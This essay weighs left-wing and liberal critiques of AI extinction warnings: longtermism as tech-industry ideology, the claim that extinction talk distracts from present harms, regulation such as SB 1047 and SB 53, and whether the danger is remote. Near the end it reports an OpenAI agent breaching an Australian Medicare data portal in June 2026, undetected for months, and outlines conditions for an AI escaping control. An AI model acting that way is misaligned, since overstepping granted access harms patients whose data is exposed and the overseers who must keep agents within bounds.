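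Schnetker told the Chaos Communication Congress, the yearly gathering of German hackers, that longtermism has a similar role today. In Schnetker's account, it turns the business goals of technology companies into a duty towards the distant future, which Schnetker calls a "computer heaven", and gives individuals an ethic that drives them to perform. The University of Erfurt's *Longtermismus* (2025), the announcement of a later lecture, adds that parts of longtermist thinking serve to justify the fight against trade unions and the technology industry's alliance with the Trump administration. In an earlier book, *Transhumanistische Mythologie*, Schnetker describes transhumanism as a political ideology and finds elements of myth in current talk of superintelligence.

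The ethic of performance is the more convincing half of the thesis. MacAskill's advice to Bankman-Fried fits it closely, since the advice made a career in finance a moral calling. Unlike Weber's Calvinists, who reinvested their profits, effective altruists are supposed to give theirs away. Pettigrew cites an estimate of 7,400 active members for the whole effective altruism movement, who would be a tiny share of the technology industry's workforce even if they all worked in it. The ethic can therefore explain the zeal of some founders and researchers, but not how the industry as a whole gets its work done.

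The other half of the claim, that longtermism is the spirit of digital capitalism, doesn't fit the dates. MacAskill coined "longtermism" in 2017, when Google and Facebook had long been giants, so it is at most the spirit of the AI boom. There are also other candidates. In *Solutionismus, Transparenz oder kollektiver Narzissmus?*, the sociologists Reitz and Draheim discuss an earlier proposal that the spirit of digital capitalism is "solutionism", the belief that technology can fix social problems, and suggest an alternative of their own. Solutionism fits more of the industry than a doctrine about the next billion years does, because it suits delivery apps as well as AI laboratories.

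Schnetker also calls longtermism the official policy of OpenAI. But the company's stated aim is that AGI should benefit all of humanity, and a person could support that aim while thinking only of people now alive. And if longtermism exists to justify AI companies, it does so unreliably, because Yudkowsky starts from the same premises and demands that the companies be shut down.

Schnetker could answer that companies take from the doctrine what suits them. Crary gives this some support when she reports that most AI leaders used to warn of extinction while insisting on building AGI, and that in Trump's second term they have moved towards plain enthusiasm. If she is right, they dropped the warning when it became inconvenient and carried on with the business. That would fit the view that the ideas serve the companies' interests, but it would also mean that the ideas have little influence of their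 own.

### Mühlhoff and authoritarian politics

That is awkward for Mühlhoff, who gives the ideas a larger part in politics. According to Mokre's review of his book, *Künstliche Intelligenz und der neue Faschismus*, Mühlhoff describes fascism as antidemocratic, ready for violence and drawn to technology, and finds all of this in the Trump administration and the technology industry. The book's central thesis is that people such as Elon Musk and Peter Thiel, and ideologies including transhumanism and longtermism, tie the AI companies to Trump. Mühlhoff's publisher also argues that talk of salvation or annihilation distracts the public from present harms. *Extrem rechte Perspektiven auf Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), a German magazine issue from apabiz on the far right and AI, makes the same criticism.

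Nobody disputes the ties between the people. Musk led the cuts to the American civil service that Mühlhoff's publisher describes as the building of an "AI state". It is harder to establish what longtermism contributed. Musk called MacAskill's 2022 book "a close match" for his own philosophy, but this is weak evidence that the book moved him towards Trump. Longtermism does not favour dictatorship either, since Bostrom's definition of existential risk covers permanent tyranny. The danger is that a leader who claims to act for trillions of unborn people has an excuse for ignoring living voters.

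There are simpler explanations than longtermism for Musk's ties to government. An interview on Verfassungsblog (2026) describes the relationship as "state symbiosis", in which he resists rules that limit his profits and uses the state's resources wherever he can. His company SpaceX carried out 95 per cent of American orbital launches in 2025. This position gives him good reason to stay close to whoever runs the government, whatever his views on the distant future.

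*Cybernetic Authoritarianism* (2026), the University of Hamburg's announcement of a lecture by Anna-Verena Nosthoff, connects Silicon Valley's authoritarian turn with cybernetics, the science of control through feedback. Nosthoff also co-wrote the essay on the pandemic in the foundation's magazine LuXemburg. Ostermayer's *Glaube an Technik die Besiedlung des Mars und Longtermism als regressive Krisenbearbeitung* (2025) treats longtermism and the dream of settling Mars as regressive ways of coping with crisis. Ostermayer worries that men like Musk and Thiel will turn people against ecological change.

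These accounts can all be partly true. To show that longtermism had an independent effect, Mühlhoff would need cases where longtermists backed authoritarian politics against their business interests, or where executives who shared those interests but not the belief declined to back such politics. Hostility to unions is not such a case, because employers opposed unions long before longtermism existed.

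## Do warnings of extinction distract from present harms?

Many critics of AI companies say little about longtermism and argue more simply that talk of extinction draws attention and regulation away from the harm AI already does, and from the companies that profit from it. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in the journal Nature whose headline made this distraction argument, urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

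The argument combines three claims: that extinction talk makes the public worry less about present harms, that it leads lawmakers to leave the companies alone, and that the danger is too remote to deserve attention. Each could be true without the others, and they need different evidence.

### The critics' case

A detailed version of this argument from the left appeared in December 2024 in PROKLA, a German journal of critical social science that the Rosa-Luxemburg-Stiftung does not publish. In *Mythos der Maschine?* ("Myth of the Machine?"), Heiland, Schütt and colleagues (2024) call apocalyptic warnings "criti-hype", a term for criticism that advertises the thing it criticises. They argue that these warnings attract capital because a machine that could end the world must be enormously powerful. They quote Sam Altman, who predicted in 2015 that AI would probably end the world but that there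 would be great companies in the meantime.

The critics want people to look at more ordinary harms. Workers in poor countries label training data for hours at low pay, and users never see them. Police forces use face recognition that can have disastrous results for people of colour. Google's carbon emissions rose by more than 13 per cent in 2023, mainly because of the computing infrastructure for AI.

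Nicolas Kayser-Bril, head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated decisions, compares AI companies with the tobacco industry. In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026), he begins with the cigarette executives who met in New York in December 1953 and decided to respond to the evidence against smoking by asking for more research. He argues that AI executives found a new method in playing up a future danger, which makes present dangers look small and suggests that only AI's makers can control it. He thinks they probably noticed how well the story worked rather than agreeing on it in secret.

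No known publication or event of the foundation makes this argument outright. Lankau comes closest, because his slides go straight from the 2023 extinction statement to ChatGPT in schools, but he leaves the audience to draw the connection. Another link is tante, who spoke in the foundation's 2024 lecture series and wrote an essay on "empty innovation" for the same issue of PROKLA under the civil name Jürgen Geuter, but this does not show what tante said about extinction in Karlsruhe.

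### What the public worries about

The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the claim about public concern in three online experiments for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June, for a total of 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice.

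One group read five headlines, each with a short lead text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ only in content. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter if they happened.

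This is how the extinction headlines changed the average rating, compared with reading nothing:

| What people rated | Scale | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12* |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | −0.42* | +0.11* |

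The asterisks mark results that could easily be due to chance, given the 69 hypotheses that Hoes and Gilardi had registered in advance. Only the drop of 0.42 in May supports the critics, and it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. It did not recur in June, when the sample was larger. The June figures are compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4, so a fall as large as May's is unlikely, at least among Americans.

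In every group, people also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so. The headlines made them more worried about extinction but no less worried about immediate harms.

*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a reply from the side that fears extinction, overstates the study by treating it as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". People can worry a great deal about both extinction and present harms, but parliaments have limited time and funders have limited money to address them. A single set of headlines is also a poor substitute for years of news coverage. In the University of Zurich's press release, Hoes says only that the long-term discussion does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey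 of research, likewise treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open the effect on funding and regulation.

Another reason to doubt that extinction talk crowds out the public's other concerns is that it doesn't move people very much. The Centre for Future Generations' *From catastrophic to concrete* advises people who want public pressure for AI regulation to talk about nearer harms such as lost jobs, because messages about extinction have not produced lasting mobilisation. Any distraction probably happens among the much smaller number of people who write laws and award grants.

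### What lawmakers did

Kayser-Bril cites an American government document from 2016 and a European Commission one from 2021 that discussed the risks of AI without mentioning the collapse of society. In September 2023, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the warning of extinction in a speech. Seconds later she praised the voluntary rules that American companies had accepted, and within months, according to Kayser-Bril, she was pushing to weaken the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI.

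The order of events fits his account, but other things changed between 2021 and 2023. ChatGPT came out, and prominent researchers who did not run AI companies, such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, began to warn of catastrophe. The EU also adopted the AI Act in 2024, after the speech. Heiland and colleagues write that the law sorts AI systems by risk and bans uses such as social scoring and manipulation, which are present harms. They mainly criticise its exemption for the military, defence and national security. Governments have their own reasons for wanting that exemption and could get it without warnings about superintelligence.

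The EU did later begin to retreat, but the liberal Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *The Discourse on Existential Risks of Artificial Intelligence* explains the retreat differently. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a chatbot about as capable as the leading American ones, trained with less money and weaker chips. Companies then argued against regulation on the grounds that the West had to win the AI race. The new American administration treated AI safety as a thing of the past, and the "AI Safety Summit" held in Britain in 2023 gave way to an "AI Action Summit" in Paris. If that is right, European regulators were retreating just as official interest in extinction was fading, so it is hard to blame the retreat on too much concern about extinction.

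The American record from 2023 doesn't fit the distraction claim well either. President Biden issued his executive order on AI that October, when the extinction debate was at its height, and it covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as catastrophic misuse. Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, had complained that same month that talk of hypothetical harms shifts money and legislative attention, but she called the order "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress also introduced bills on deepfakes, privacy and workers' rights in the same half-year, though introducing a bill takes little effort. Donald Trump revoked the whole order in January 2025, including its protections against present harms.

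Britain's summit is better evidence for the critics. Three of its four round tables on risk dealt with subjects related to extinction, and the fourth had to cover democracy, human rights and fairness together. The organisers answered that existing international processes and national policy could best handle such harms, which is a reasonable division of labour if somebody does handle them.

The clearest test of whether extinction talk protects companies is SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in 2024. The Center for AI Safety, the organisation behind the extinction statement, had helped to draft the bill. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil 2026) describes it as a plan for an oversight board, compulsory safety tests and legal liability for large companies, and criticises its framing as alarmist. OpenAI and Meta opposed the bill, and the governor vetoed it. The companies'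 opposition is evidence against the view that they use fear of extinction to avoid regulation, because here that fear had led to a bill that would have regulated them.

Its successor, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days ("New York RAISE Act", The Paypers, November 2026). These duties are lighter than those in the vetoed bill, but they are legally binding and fall on the biggest companies. SB 53 addresses catastrophic risks, however, and does nothing for people refused loans by an algorithm or for data labellers. Extinction talk has therefore influenced which duties lawmakers impose, but this is a weaker charge than Kayser-Bril's.

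Bareis and colleagues also argue that extinction talk reached the centre of American policy partly through the ties between Trump's circle and Elon Musk, Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen. Musk has warned of extinction, but Andreessen wrote an essay called "Why AI Will Save the World". The administration also dismisses AI safety, which makes it a poor example of the influence of extinction warnings.

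### Money and computing power

The critics make a stronger case when they describe who controls the industry. Heiland and colleagues report that Amazon had 32 per cent of the cloud market, Microsoft 22 and Google 11, almost two thirds in total. Nearly everyone who wants to build a large model has to rent from one of these companies or enter a partnership with one. Heiland and colleagues also argue that computing power now matters more than exclusive data, which fits the rise of OpenAI better than Daum's theory did. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute told a conference of the German Greens that European start-ups often strengthen the large companies, since many aim to be bought by one. *Big Tech Versus the Common Good*, from the publicly funded Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin, also describes a technology race dominated by a few powerful players.

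This concentration would have happened without any warnings about extinction. The same companies dominated the cloud before 2023, and larger models need more computers regardless. The warnings could still help to keep the concentration in place, for instance if governments accepted that only the present leaders can be trusted with the technology. A licensing system that small firms could not afford would have that effect. SB 53 avoids the problem by putting its main duties on large developers.

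AlgorithmWatch's position paper *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, September 2025) makes a cleverer argument about money, which is that extinction is a convenient risk for a company to worry about. If AI stays under control, the company keeps its profits, and if it does not, nobody will be left to care about them, so worrying costs the company nothing. That holds as long as the worry stays abstract. Liability for damage, of the kind SB 1047 proposed, would have cost companies money.

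Loi and colleagues also describe how donors reach lawmakers. Open Philanthropy, a funder that grew out of effective altruism, directed $336 million to AI safety research. Its fellowship programme placed a technology adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and Heinrich became one of four senators who led the Senate's AI forums the following year. The placement is evidence of access, which voters are entitled to know about, but it does not establish whether Heinrich neglected present harms as a result.

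Funding for work on extinction risk would distract from present harms only if it took money away from work on those harms. In November 2023 ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on AI's current harms. Earlier that year the Ford and MacArthur foundations had between them made large grants to groups such as the Algorithmic Justice League and Timnit Gebru's research institute, DAIR. Google searches for such organisations and their best-known researchers were about as common or more common after the extinction debate of spring 2023 than before it, and several of the researchers gained Twitter followers faster than before. ChatGPT had increased interest in everything to do with AI, so these trends can't show that the extinction debate helped. But the grants and the trends count against the idea that the debate deprived work on present harms of money or attention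 in its first year, though a slower shift among funders would not have shown up so soon.

### Is the danger too remote?

This would matter less if the danger were as far-fetched as critics think. The Washington Post, also quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, called it "a purely hypothetical risk". But a nuclear war between great powers is also hypothetical, and few people think governments should wait for one before taking precautions. To dismiss the danger, critics would have to argue that it is too improbable or too far off to need precautions.

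To find the assumptions behind the warnings, Bareis and colleagues searched two academic databases in September 2024. They found 188 different papers and kept the 81 that dealt mainly with existential risk from AI. Many made bold claims with little support. A considerable share tied the loss of control to machines becoming conscious or self-aware, and one author expected AI to develop motives once it grasped its own mortality. Few discussed the companies, infrastructure and politics that any such AI would depend on.

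Those papers deserve the criticism, but it doesn't apply to arguments that don't rely on consciousness. Bareis and colleagues also note that blogs, books and commentaries dominate this debate, but they excluded them because they wanted peer-reviewed work. Their sample may therefore have missed many of the best and worst arguments.

Loi and colleagues object instead to the numbers. People can learn a coin's chance of landing heads by tossing it many times, but the estimates for superintelligence come from asking experts about something that has never happened. Hoes and Gilardi cite one such survey, in which the median machine learning researcher put the chance of an outcome like extinction at 5 per cent. It would be unwise to multiply that figure by 10^16 future lives and trust the result. But the critics need to show that the probability is tiny, and uncertainty about it does not show that.

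An event of 2026 bears on how remote the danger is. On 6 October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, along with a version that a computer can check line by line. The conjecture had been one of the central open problems in theoretical computer science. It implies that, for many problems of finding the best arrangement, no efficient program can do even slightly better than the standard approximate methods, unless a widely held belief about computation is wrong. Scott Aaronson reported in "The Mathocalypse" (October 2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction.

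This is hard to reconcile with how *Mythos der Maschine?* describes AI. In 2024 Heiland and colleagues endorsed the description of language models as "stochastic parrots", which string words together by probability without regard to meaning. They also cited the historian Lorraine Daston's view that systems trained on past data are structurally conservative, though they allowed that breakthroughs might come. Mathematics suits AI because a program can check whether a proof is right, so success there does not guarantee skill at business or war. Still, nobody can now dismiss the danger by saying that AI only rearranges what people have already worked out.

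The other event, which concerns control, took place in June 2026, when an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age in "Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach" (November 2026).

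An agent that breaks into one portal is still far from escaping everyone's control. Extinction would also require a system to have the means to kill or disempower people everywhere, withstand attempts to stop it, and act in a way that caused extinction. Neither the proof nor the breach shows that a system would meet any of these conditions, and together they don't give a probability of extinction. They do show that AI can already make discoveries that experts had tried and failed to make, and that one of the leading companies does not always keep its agents within bounds. Both are premises in the case for worrying about extinction, and critics could once call them speculative.

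The breach is also a present harm of the kind that AlgorithmWatch investigates. It involved a public service, a private company and a government that found out three months late. A duty to report such incidents quickly would help both people who care about patients' data and people who fear a loss of control, without either group having to persuade the other.

### What is left-wing about the critique

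The distraction argument is common well beyond the left. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation, which is close to Germany's pro-market Free Democrats, published an article that covers much of the same ground as the critique in PROKLA. The article traces the debate to billionaires who fund effective altruism, and argues that fear of AI draws attention from bias and data privacy and that nobody asks about monopolies. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee also thought the apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers. The committee identified cyberattacks, terrorist content, child abuse material and disinformation as nearer dangers, but added that catastrophe could not be ruled out.

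AlgorithmWatch's 2025 position paper takes a middle view and is more careful than Kayser-Bril's 2026 article. In it, Loi and colleagues take long-term risks seriously and accept that future people matter. They object to focusing only on superintelligence and to treating its arrival as inevitable, because that presents a political choice as a fact to which everyone must adapt. They also suggest a route to catastrophe that they think gets too little attention, in which human rights violations weaken democracy, weak democracies fail to cooperate, and the world then cannot deal with a danger such as runaway AI. Their remedies include assessing how AI systems affect fundamental rights and studying chatbots' answers about elections.

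The claim that present and long-term concerns must conflict as long as longtermist methods dominate goes too far. It may be true of strong longtermism, but people who worry about a catastrophe because it would endanger those now alive can weigh its harm and the harm from a biased algorithm by the same ordinary measure.

These critics differ in what they think is wrong with the industry and what they would do about it. The Naumann Foundation wants to know who pays for research on existential risk and who advises politicians, and it asks for a "democratic vision" centred on people. AlgorithmWatch wants rights, participation and accountability. Heiland and colleagues start from labour and profit. They describe AI as the product of collective human work, much of it badly paid and out of sight, and say companies develop it for profit even where other uses, such as democratic planning of the economy,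 would be possible. Such planning is close in spirit to Daum's "CERN", and the liberals suggest nothing like it.

The article on the UN compact also argues that wealthy parties in the global North define the most important risk by what they themselves fear, and so play down suffering that is already happening elsewhere. The pay and conditions of workers who label data for AI companies, for example, are a grievance whether or not a superintelligence ever exists.

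Ownership of AI also matters more if AI is powerful, so Heiland and colleagues gain little by linking their case to the claim that AI's power is largely a myth. If AI were mostly hype, control of it would be a bad investment. The fact that three companies rent out most of the computers matters much more if AI can do what the people who fear it expect.
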